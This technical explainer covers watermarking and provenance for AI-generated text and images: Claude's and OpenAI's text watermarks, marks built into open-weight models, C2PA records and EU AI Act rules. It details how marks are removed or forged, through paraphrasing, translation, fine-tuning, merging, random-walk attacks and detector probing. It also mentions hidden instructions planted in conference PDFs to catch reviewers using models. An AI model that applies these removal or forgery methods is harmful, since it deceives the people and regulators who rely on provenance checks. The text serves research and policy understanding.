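The most common concern was that the watermark makes the text worse. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called it a perversion of writing. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* explains that the text may lose precision because the model will sometimes choose a less exact word that the watermark favours. Anthropic replies that the model already chose at random between acceptable words, and that the watermark changes only the source of the random numbers. It also says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity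 or readability.

Aaronson makes the same argument more bluntly. Until the software picks the words, there are only possible documents, so the watermark has no original to spoil. A distortion-free mark is as likely to lead to the better word as to the worse one. Gruber later accepted that this could be true but thought it highly unlikely. His objection would be reasonable against a green list, which changes the probabilities of words. Whether it is reasonable against Anthropic's system depends on the settings, and the company has not released matched samples with and without the watermark that would let others test this.

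Other critics contradicted each other, some saying that the mark is useless because people can easily remove it and others complaining that nobody can escape it. Anthropic says that light editing will probably leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite will remove it, which is consistent with published tests of similar methods.

It also says that it adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. This is the only assurance that outsiders can check on Claude itself, by inspecting each character of the text and counting the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues report that it holds.

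### Other companies that mark text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. OpenAI tested Aaronson's method years ago but did not release it, mainly because its leaders feared losing customers. In a survey that Willison (2024) cites, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a competitor's product did not.

OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents a watermark called textGrain as a response to the AI Act. OpenAI planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU within weeks, and developers anywhere can turn it on for certain models. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token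 psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

These rates are higher than the ones Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text, but the tests used different models and texts, so the results don't show which method is better. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded SynthID-Text in the company's own comparisons, but it has published no figures from them.

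About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking generated content. Signing does not show that a company already watermarks text, and the code accepts other ways of marking it. Each company that uses a watermark has its own key, so a negative result from one detector does not rule out another company's watermark. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported in December that the public still had no effective way to check text.

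### A separate key for each account

The published SynthID-Text method does not identify users, because it marks everyone's text with the same key. Critics also suspect that the watermark secretly does identify them, and a provider could make it do so by giving each account its own key, without changing anything else. To trace a text, the provider would run the detector with each key and see which one matched.

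Such a search needs more text than an ordinary check. In the example with 80 green tokens out of 200, a text has about a 2 in a million chance of matching an unrelated key that well. If the provider has a million accounts, about two innocent accounts would match by accident. With 400 tokens and the same share of green tokens, the chance for each key falls to about 3 in 100 billion, and the expected number of accidental matches falls to 3 in 100,000.

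A provider could also use a few keys to record less specific information, such as roughly when it generated a text, by changing the key every month. One reader suggested this in the comments on Aaronson's post and asked whether special keys could expose accounts that resell access to Claude. Aaronson replied that a watermark could at least record which model wrote the text and perhaps a few more bits of information.

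Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a conversation. Outsiders can't confirm this, because it depends on how many keys the company has and whom it assigns them to. A text marked with an account's own key looks the same as one marked with a shared key. A public detector that returns only yes or no wouldn't let them confirm it, since it could try thousands of keys before returning a result.

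Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside test can distinguish the two arrangements, which may be slightly too strong. If a fixed key makes repeated responses more alike, someone with two accounts could send both the same prompt thousands of times and check whether they favour the same words in the same places. But a provider could hide the pattern by varying its seeds or changing its keys often. Even a clear result would cover only those two accounts, and the provider could still use separate keys for others it wanted to watch. Checking the assurance for all users would require an independent auditor with access to the key records, and Nemecek and colleagues found that no accredited body exists to do this.

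A provider that keeps its users' conversations can also trace a text by searching them for the passage, with or without a watermark. Separate keys for each account would matter most after the provider has deleted those records.

A provider could instead design the watermark so that no single text reveals much. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a version of the green-list method that mathematically limits how much evidence any one text can contribute. A verifier can still estimate what share of a large collection carries the mark. A university could use such a watermark to learn roughly how many of its students' essays came from a model, but not to accuse a particular student.

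## Marking content from models that users run themselves

Claude's users cannot turn off its watermark because Anthropic runs the program that picks each token. People who download a model's weights run that program themselves, so they can leave out the watermarking step. The model's probabilities carry no mark until the program adds one. To mark content from an open-weight model, a provider has to make the weights produce the mark.

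### Three places to mark an image

Most image generators are diffusion models. A typical one starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt, until it has a compressed description of a picture. A separate network, the decoder, then turns this description into pixels.

Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed in 2023, marks the starting noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture. The program draws most of the noise at random but arranges part of its frequency pattern in rings. To check a picture, the verifier runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings. Google's SynthID for images instead uses a neural network to add an invisible signal to the finished picture.

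Users who run the model themselves can avoid both marks. Their program generates the starting noise, so it can use ordinary noise instead of marked noise, and it can save the finished picture without marking it. The original public code for Stable Diffusion marked finished pictures, but users could stop this by deleting one line.

A mark in the decoder is harder to avoid, because the user needs a decoder to get any picture at all. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, develops ways to adapt image generators so that everything they produce carries a watermark. One of them, Stable Signature, trains the decoder to emit a fixed string of bits:

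1. Train two networks together. One hides a random 48-bit string in a picture, and the other, the extractor, reads the string back even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture.
2. Discard the first network and choose one secret string for the model.
3. Fine-tune the decoder with two penalties. One applies when the extractor reads a wrong bit, and the other when the picture differs visibly from what the original decoder would have made.

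The provider then releases the model with the new decoder and keeps the extractor. To test a picture, the verifier runs the extractor and counts how many bits match the secret string. If each bit read from an innocent picture is like a fair coin toss, the chance that at least m of k bits match is

Σ C(k, i) / 2ᵏ, summed from i = m to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. An innocent picture matches 24 of 48 bits on average. Of the 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, about 88 million agree with the secret one in at least 41 places, so a threshold of 41 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 10 million. A marked picture can lose seven bits to cropping or compression and still pass.

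A provider could also give each recipient a decoder with a different string. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that an unmarked picture matches any of their strings rises to about 3 in 10,000.

The coin-toss assumption needs checking on real photographs, because an extractor may read some bits as 1 more often than 0. A user can also fine-tune the decoder on unmarked pictures, or replace it if somebody has published an unmarked one that fits the model. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) reported that fine-tuning removed the mark while the pictures still looked good.

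### Training a language model to imitate a watermark

When a copier trains a student model on watermarked text, the student picks up traces of the watermark. A provider can deliberately use the same effect to build a watermark into its own model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this method, which comes from *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. The provider can fine-tune its model on text written by a watermarked copy, or train the model to match the watermarked copy's probabilities at every token. If the watermark would raise the chance of a green token from 25% to 71%, the model learns to produce green tokens 71% of the time without a separate watermarking step. The user's program therefore needs no changes, and the provider can use the ordinary green-list detector.

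However, the model learns the rule imperfectly. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, trained Llama 3-8B on text with a weak green-list watermark. The detection AUC was 0.99 for the watermarked copy's text but only 0.84 for the trained model's. When the green list depended on two preceding tokens instead of one, even a stronger watermark gave an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, each with its own list, and the model sees only a small share of them in training.

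Providers therefore have to use simple rules, which have drawbacks. A list that depends on one preceding token is easier for outsiders to work out and more likely to cause false alarms with an unlucky key.

### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model without any training. It adds a small random number to every weight in one matrix, drawing the numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. These numbers, ξ, are the secret key. The changes barely affect the quality of the text, but they make some wordings slightly more likely and others slightly less.

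To test a text, the verifier runs the original model on it and calculates the gradient, g. This list has one number for each weight in the matrix, showing how much the text's log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. If the noise made this text more likely, ξ and g will tend to point the same way. The test statistic is

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

where ξ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

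Suppose the matrix had only three weights, with σ = 0.01, ξ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) and g = (3, −4, 0). Then ξ · g = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 and ‖g‖ = 5, so ψ = 0.11/0.05 = 2.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. A real matrix has millions of weights, but the calculation is the same.

If the noise did not influence the text, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whatever g is. Block and colleagues prove this with almost no assumptions, and it holds for text by people and by other models. Their formula also includes the prompt, which a verifier seldom knows. Leaving the prompt out cannot raise the false-positive rate, though it may make marked text harder to detect.

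As with other watermarks, the guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, so a provider should test its chosen noise pattern on many kinds of text before release.

The provider also has to keep the original weights private. Anyone who had them could use the unmarked model, or subtract them from the marked weights to recover the noise. This rules out GaussMark and other marks in the weights for models that are already public.

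Stronger noise is easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text more. *MarkTune* (2025) tries to improve this trade-off by fine-tuning the model with GaussMark's test statistic as a reward, so that it learns to write good text that is easy to detect.

### What survives changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 2-7B with each method, changed the weights in ways users commonly do, and had each resulting model write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of texts detected at a false-positive rate of 5%.

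| Change to the model | Imitated green list | Imitated distortion-free watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 77% | 97% |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda method) | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 9% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 10% | 29% |
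| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 12% | 66% |

Rounding and removing weights did little damage to the marks, probably because both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so the marks should survive in most of the compressed copies on Hugging Face. Fine-tuning damaged the marks much more, even though nobody was trying to remove them. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so it could be off by about ten percentage points, but that would not change the overall pattern.

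The last row makes the mark look more durable than it would be in a model that people use for mathematics. All the texts in the table continue news articles, and the researchers found that a mark fades faster in text on the subject of the fine-tuning.

More training on watermarked text makes the watermark somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate was 91%, compared with 66% for the usual amount of training. After 2,500 steps on web text, it was 84%, compared with 73%. Training a large model this way would be expensive.

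### Newer methods

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a green-list rule into the model's last layer, which multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. It replaces W with W + GSP. P converts h into numbers that reflect the meaning of the text so far, S uses these numbers to select one of a fixed set of green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Since the rule consists of multiplications, the provider can combine W and GSP into one matrix before release, so the user gets a model with the usual parts and no separate watermarking step to skip.

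The detector computes the ratio of each token's probabilities under the marked and original models, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found at least 99.9% of 200-token texts from Llama 2-7B. GaussMark and the imitated green list reached only 45–55% at similar text quality. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left detection close to 100%. After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, the detector found every news text, but only 70% of the answers to instructions.

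A user could also reset the last layer and train a new one. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens, the resulting model wrote much worse text, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15 for the marked model. But the mark did weaken when they fine-tuned the model on about 60 million tokens of web text, even though they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

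OpenStamp does not give an exact p-value. The typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the provider has to set the detection threshold using samples of such text. A threshold based on news articles might be wrong for legal contracts or computer code.

Because the model learns the rule imperfectly, Xue and colleagues train it together with a small network that assigns the token preferences, so that the rule moves towards one the model can learn. They also identify the weight changes that would erase the mark fastest, and train the model to be less sensitive to them. Their method, OpenMark, detected 92% of texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

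Under the same test, detection fell to 28% after an equal merge with the unmarked original and to 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. The best earlier methods tested scored 14% and 8%. Despite this improvement, the detector still misses about five out of six texts after fine-tuning, which makes it little help to someone with a single suspicious message.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, prepare the model for merges during training. At each step they mix its current weights θ with the original weights θ₀,

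αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They then adjust θ so that the mixture, not just the marked model, imitates the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Before any merge, the new model was about as easy to detect as one trained in the usual way.

Users seldom have the unmarked original, so they usually merge models that all descend from the marked one. Scharff and colleagues also tested this case. They fine-tuned one marked copy of Llama 3.1-8B on German and another on mathematics, then merged the two. The merged model was easier to detect than either parent. Merging may have undone some of the damage that fine-tuning did to the mark, because both parents had kept some of the same mark but had changed in different ways.

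Fine-tuning itself remains the larger problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it cut detection in these experiments from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

### "Unremovable" watermarks

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, give a mathematical proof that users cannot remove the watermark without making the model worse. The model's last layer adds a fixed amount, called a bias, to each token's score. To mark the model, they add a secret random number to each token's bias, so tokens with a positive number appear slightly more often in the model's text. To test a text, the verifier adds up the secret numbers of all the different tokens in it. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text.

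The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Marking the model moves this point a distance proportional to √n in a random direction. The attacker could undo the mark by moving the same distance straight back, but doesn't know the direction. In a space with so many dimensions, a guess will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the right direction. The attacker therefore has to move a distance proportional to n/√(log n) to remove the mark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 60 times as far as the provider moved, ignoring constant factors. The proof counts distance from the original biases as loss of quality, so such a large move ruins the model.

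For this argument, Christ and colleagues assume that, after seeing the marked model, the attacker's best guess for the original biases is the marked biases, with equal uncertainty in every direction. They accept that the claim would fail against someone who knew enough about good text to train their own model. The proof for detection from text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases and that the text is varied enough.

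For many popular models, the attacker would also know that the original biases were effectively zero, because Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no biases in the last layer. A provider who used this method would have to add them, and anyone who inspected the model would notice the addition. Deleting the added biases would restore the original model exactly.

Fine-tuning also gives the attacker some of the knowledge that the proof assumes they lack, because ordinary text shows how often each token should appear. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, this mark was detected more often than the others after an equal merge, in 93% of texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. But 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text reduced detection from 98% to 24% without worsening the model's perplexity.

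Christ and colleagues tested a less informed attacker, who adds more random noise to the biases. With noise as strong as the mark, the detector still found more than 80% of texts from a strongly marked model. At twice that strength, the quality score fell to zero before the detection rate fell below 50%. These results support the proof for an attacker who changes the biases at random, but they do not show that the mark survives an attacker who trains the model on good text or deletes the biases.

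### One signal for the model and its text

A mark on a model can help identify copies of it without marking the text they produce. If a hosted model gives a planted response to a secret prompt, the verifier learns that it may be a copy, but an ordinary email from the same model looks like any other. SynthID-Text marks text from the provider's own service but not the model itself, so if the weights leak, a copy run without the watermarking program produces unmarked text.

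One signal can identify both a model and its text if the weights produce it in ordinary answers. Christ and colleagues' key does both. A verifier with access to a suspect model's weights subtracts the original biases and checks whether the difference matches the secret numbers. The verifier can also use these numbers to test about 300 tokens of text without access to the weights. PROSE, the planted habit of phrasing conclusions in certain ways, works similarly for answers on one subject.

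A detector that gives only weak evidence about a single text can still help identify the model behind a hosted service, because a verifier can test many answers. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, OpenMark's detector finds 17% of the marked model's texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts. A verifier who suspects that a service runs a copy of the model can ask it 100 ordinary questions and expect about 17 flagged answers from a copy, compared with one from an unrelated model. If the errors are independent, an unrelated model would produce ten or more flagged answers only about 8 times in 100 million, while a copy would do so about 98% of the time.

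A mark too weak to show where a particular message came from can therefore still be strong enough to expose a hosted copy of the model. The verifier doesn't need secret prompts, so the host can't avoid detection by recognising and blocking them, but it could still weaken the mark by rewriting every answer.

This calculation depends on how often the detector wrongly flags text from unrelated models. Xue and colleagues marked three models and found that each detector flagged 91–92% of its own model's texts and 0.4–1.3% of the others'. At 1.3%, an unrelated model would still reach ten flagged answers out of 100 less than once in a million tests. But if a detector wrongly flagged 10% of text on some subject, an unrelated model would average ten flagged answers out of 100 on that subject, so this test also needs unrelated models as controls.

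Even a reliable match does not prove that the service hosts a copy. As with PROSE, the service's model could have learned the pattern from marked text, or the service could be forwarding questions to somebody else's copy. Access to the weights would help tell these cases apart.

A match in a single text shows at most that the marked model or something derived from it probably produced the words. It cannot show which user was responsible unless the provider gave each recipient's copy its own key.

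## Removing, forging and checking marks of origin

People who run a model themselves can weaken its mark by altering the weights. Anyone can edit marked content until a detector no longer recognises it, or put a provider's mark on content that the provider's model never produced. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) judge marks by whether they survive ordinary changes, whether outsiders can forge them, and whether anyone can check them without a secret. Signed records are hard to forge and anyone can check them, but they are easy to remove. Watermarks are harder to remove, but some can be forged, and usually only the provider can check them.

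### How a signed record works

Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or AI service makes a record, called a manifest, in four steps:

1. It writes down facts about the file, such as which program made it, when, and whether a model generated it.
2. It computes a hash of the content and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who owns that key.
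4. It stores the record in the file.

To verify the file, a program recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. If another C2PA program edits the picture, it adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one in the file's history.

A forger would need either the private key or a different file with the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find such a file. But the signature proves only who signed the record, and the record itself may be false. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken.

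A C2PA record is easy to lose. A program that doesn't support C2PA may leave it out when saving a copy, and a screenshot contains only the pixels. Because records are so easily lost, and most genuine pictures never had one, a missing record is no evidence of deception. If the record stays but a single bit of the content changes, its hash no longer matches the content.

Platforms also make little use of the records they receive. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

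Fairoze and colleagues describe a partial remedy called soft binding. The record's owner keeps a copy elsewhere, and a verifier can use a watermark in the picture, or a hash designed to tolerate small changes, to find that copy. However, anyone who can forge the link between the picture and the record could attach somebody else's record to the wrong picture.

### What editing does to a text watermark

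Ordinary text has nowhere to store a signed record, so its mark has to be in the choice of words. Editing the text weakens the mark by more than the share of words changed.

The 200-token text in the earlier example had 80 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a token keeps its signal only if it and the one before it both survive, because each green list depends on the preceding token. The probability of that is 0.75², or 56%, so the excess falls from 30 green tokens to about 17, and the z-score from 4.9 to 2.8.

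SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens, so five tokens in a row must survive for the mark on the last one to be detectable, which happens only 24% of the time. A mark with the same initial z-score of 4.9 would drop to about 1.2. The text would have to be about 18 times as long to restore the original score, compared with three times for the green list. Edits confined to one paragraph weaken the mark much less, because they leave the other paragraphs intact.

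Rijo's article on OpenAI's textGrain watermark reports that changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%, far below the rates for unedited prose.

Paraphrasing weakens a green-list mark by changing most of the words. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues used one language model to reword green-list text from another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 100% to about 57%. Some signal usually remains, because people and models reuse phrases when they paraphrase. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark in text that people had thoroughly paraphrased, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

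Translation does more damage, since it replaces every word. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) found that passing text through another language reduced the AUC from 0.95 to 0.67. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from such studies that watermarks survive light edits but not translation. These experiments used much weaker models than today's. A current model can probably rewrite text more thoroughly without reducing its quality, so watermarks may now be even harder to detect after rewriting.

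A provider can recover some of the detection lost to paraphrasing by storing its outputs and searching them for a text with a similar meaning. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, a search of 15 million stored outputs found 80–97% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. But many customers would not want the provider to store what they generate.

### What processing does to an image watermark

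Designers can train image watermarks to survive the changes they expect, such as cropping, compression and resizing. Stable Signature, the mark in an image model's decoder, still identified more than 90% of pictures after cropping removed nine-tenths of the content, at a false-positive rate below one in a million. A C2PA record would fail after any of these changes unless the program that made the change signed a new one.

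Generative models are a bigger threat to watermarks than common image processing. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* reports that common processing removed no more than 3% of the watermarks made with RivaGAN, one of the sturdier methods, while having a model reconstruct the picture removed 93–99%. In a removal contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the winning team erased about 96% of the marks with little visible damage to the images.

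A provider can expect a good image watermark to survive an ordinary upload to a website, but not a removal attempt by a determined person with the right software. But removal test results for one watermark are a poor guide to how well another will hold up, and companies seldom publish their own tests.

### The impossibility argument

Better engineering can raise the cost of removal, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can't make removal impossible under two assumptions about the attacker:

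- The attacker can judge quality, meaning they can tell whether a changed answer is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

The attacker doesn't need the key, the original model or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The proof treats all good answers to a prompt as points in a network, with two points linked if one small change turns one answer into the other. The attacker starts at the marked answer and makes small random changes, rejecting any that would lower the quality. After enough steps, the answer they reach hardly depends on where they started, so it is in effect a random good answer.

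A useful detector can't flag many random good answers, or it would constantly accuse innocent writers. If it flags a share f of them, and the walk comes within a distance ε of a perfectly random choice, the chance that it flags the attacker's final text is at most

f + ε.

If f is 1% and ε is 0.5%, the mark survives at most 1.5% of the time, however strong it was at first. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists, and removed all three with a small loss of quality.

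The assumptions are plausible for an essay or a product review, which a model that needs little compute can both alter and judge. They are weaker for a legal opinion or a mathematical proof, where one small change can introduce an error the attacker misses. The walk may also need many steps, each with its own quality check. The theorem sets no fixed limit on the number of steps, so the attack may be impractical for some kinds of content.

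Watermarks still have a more modest use. Many people who pass off generated text as their own will copy it unchanged or edit it lightly, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a detector would miss such text. Someone who posts thousands of messages a day has to pay to remove the mark from each one. Nemecek and colleagues make a similar point about the public argument over Claude, saying that the theorem shows that a watermark can be escaped, but not that escaping it is easy.

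A skilled attacker with an unmarked model good enough to rewrite a marked text well could often have used that model to write the text in the first place, which is simpler than removing the mark.

### How innocent content can appear generated

Removing a mark of origin can hide that content was generated by AI, whereas forging one makes content appear to come from a model that did not produce it. A forger might put a company's watermark on hateful text to embarrass the company, or put an image generator's mark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake.

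*Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on text watermarks by what the forger has access to. Someone who holds the secret key can mark any text, because most schemes use the same key to make the mark and to detect it. A provider that gave its key to outside checkers would therefore also enable them to forge the mark. Someone without the key can collect many marked answers and train a model on them to imitate the pattern. The same effect lets a provider recognise a student model trained on its outputs, but here the forger uses it to produce text that appears to come from the provider's model.

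The last kind of attack needs only one marked text and access to a detector. If Claude writes that a medicine is safe for children, a forger can change "safe" to "unsafe" and leave the rest alone. The detector still finds the mark, so the provider appears to have written the false warning. Designers build marks to survive light editing, and making them more robust makes this attack easier.

Image watermarks have a similar weakness. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which attackers copied a watermark pattern from a single reference picture onto other pictures.

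The standard false-positive guarantee for a watermark covers only people who act independently of the key, as Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. Someone who has seen marked text no longer meets that condition, even if they are honest. A writer who reads a lot of a model's text and borrows its phrases might therefore trigger the detector more often than the published rate implies.

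### Putting a signature inside the text

A digital signature would stop forgery, but an ordinary one becomes invalid after any change to the text. Zhou and colleagues therefore hide two signals in the same text. The provider's software signs the model's first few tokens. For each later token, it goes down a ranked list of candidates and takes the first one whose hash matches the next bit of the signature. The ranking depends partly on a secret random sequence, which leaves a weaker statistical signal throughout the text.

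Anyone with the public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the signed text is probably as the model wrote it. If the signature fails but the statistical signal is present, the model probably wrote the text and somebody later changed it. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" would usually break the signature, though not always, because a replacement word has an even chance of matching the same bit.

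In February 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a *robust signature*, which accepts a message close to one that the provider signed and rejects any message far from every signed message. It uses a special kind of hash that lets a verifier tell from two short hashes alone whether the original messages are close. They prove that a text watermark built this way is undetectable without the key, survives a limited number of substitutions and can't feasibly be forged. They also present a version that anyone can check.

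The proof covers only substitutions. Inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the text may count as far from the original even though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

A verifier also can't tell who is responsible for a changed meaning from how close a text is to the model's original, because replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes only one word. Lin and colleagues therefore add a recovery step, in which the detector reconstructs the model's original passage. A verifier who sees both versions can tell that the model called the medicine safe and somebody else changed the word. A teacher could use the same step to see what a student took from a model and judge whether that was allowed.

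Unforgeable marks are of limited use for detecting distillation. An undetectable mark has no pattern that a student model could feasibly learn, so it would show up in the student's output only in passages the student had memorised almost word for word. A provider that wants both protection from forgery and evidence of distillation would probably need two different marks.

### Why images are harder

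Fairoze and colleagues first build an image mark that anyone can check and nobody can forge. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The software halves every value, rounds down, signs the result and hides the signature in the lowest bit of each original value. This might change a 201 to 200, which is too small a difference to see. Both values give 100 when halved and rounded down, so the signed content stays the same. The scheme needs no attached record, but compressing the picture again scrambles the lowest bits and destroys the signature.

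For the signature to stay valid after compression, it has to cover what the picture looks like instead of its exact pixels. A neural network can summarise a picture as an embedding, a list of numbers that should barely change when someone crops or compresses the picture. The provider signs the embedding and hides it and the signature in the picture with a robust watermark. A verifier extracts both, checks the signature, and checks that the signed embedding is close to a new one computed from the picture.

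Fairoze and colleagues prove that this works if the embedding is good enough, but find that current embeddings aren't. An attacker can alter an unrelated picture, often invisibly, until its embedding matches that of the signed picture, and then transfer the hidden signature to it. The attack was somewhat less effective against more capable image models, though the correlation was weak. They conclude that such a mark is possible in theory but would require a major advance in deep learning.

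Text is easier to compare than photographs because it consists of separate symbols, and a program can count how many differ. A program cannot use such a count to determine whether two photographs show the same thing.

Ko and Kim instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Their generator marks a picture's starting noise at 1,000 positions, using a pattern derived from a secret key and from details such as the prompt and the random seed. It then publishes a proof that it marked the noise this way. The proof covers 32 of the positions, selected by a hash that includes the finished pixels. If 100 positions were wrong, all 32 would still pass about 3% of the time. If half were wrong, that would happen less than once in 4 billion attempts.

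A verifier can choose between two checks. The quick one takes 0.72 seconds and looks only for the pattern. It still works after common changes to the picture, but it relies on the generator having marked the picture honestly. The full check also guards against a dishonest generator by verifying the proof, which the researchers estimate takes 17 seconds to produce. Because the proof is tied to the exact pixels, a picture fails the full check once anyone compresses it again.

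| Mark | Survives common changes | Resists forgery | Anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | No | Yes, while the private key is safe | Yes |
| Ordinary watermark with a secret key | Often | No | Only with the key holder's help |
| Lin and colleagues' text watermark | Limited substitutions | Yes | Yes, in one version |
| Signature in the lowest bits of a picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| PP-Mark, quick check | Yes | Only if the generator is honest | Yes |
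| PP-Mark, full check | No | Yes | Yes |

### Who should be able to run a detector

For an ordinary watermark, the provider must decide whom to trust with the detector. Opening it to everyone would help people who might otherwise be deceived by generated content, but it would also help anyone who wants to remove the mark. They could test each edited version and stop as soon as the mark disappears, instead of guessing how much editing is enough and perhaps spoiling the text or stopping too early. A forger can also use the detector's results to adjust unmarked content until it is detected as marked.

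*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) identifies two more risks. An inspector given a key to check a company's published reports could also use it on confidential drafts, and a stranger could scan someone's public posts to learn which subjects that person asks AI about.

A provider can limit the damage by approving each user of the detector, capping the number of checks per user, and returning only yes or no. These measures slow attackers but also require outsiders to trust the provider's answers.

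Huang and colleagues instead restrict the key. A classifier gives each generated text a label, such as its subject, and the software derives the watermark from a master key and that label. The provider can issue a limited key that works only for certain labels. At a scientific conference, for example, the person overseeing robotics papers could check them for the watermark, while marked papers on other subjects would look unmarked to that person. If the key leaked, it would expose only the watermark used for robotics papers.

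That person could still help an author clean up a robotics paper. The scheme also needs a classifier that gives a text the same label before and after editing. If the label changes, the detector computes the wrong pattern and fails to find the mark.

Conferences have already tried cruder methods. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, hid instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers to catch those who broke the rules by pasting papers into a language model. Huang and colleagues report that this exposed hundreds of violations, but that reviewers who knew about the trick could easily avoid it.

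### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks in their outputs, so that others can detect that a model made or altered the content. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Source code is exempt, as are very short sequences of characters and standard editing. Under the Commission's reading, the near-chance detection that Nemecek and colleagues measured on code would not break the law,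 although they assume that providers must make code detectable too.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. According to the Code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so signatories must give most images, audio, video and formatted documents both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The Code specifically requires a watermark for plain text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed most marked prose.

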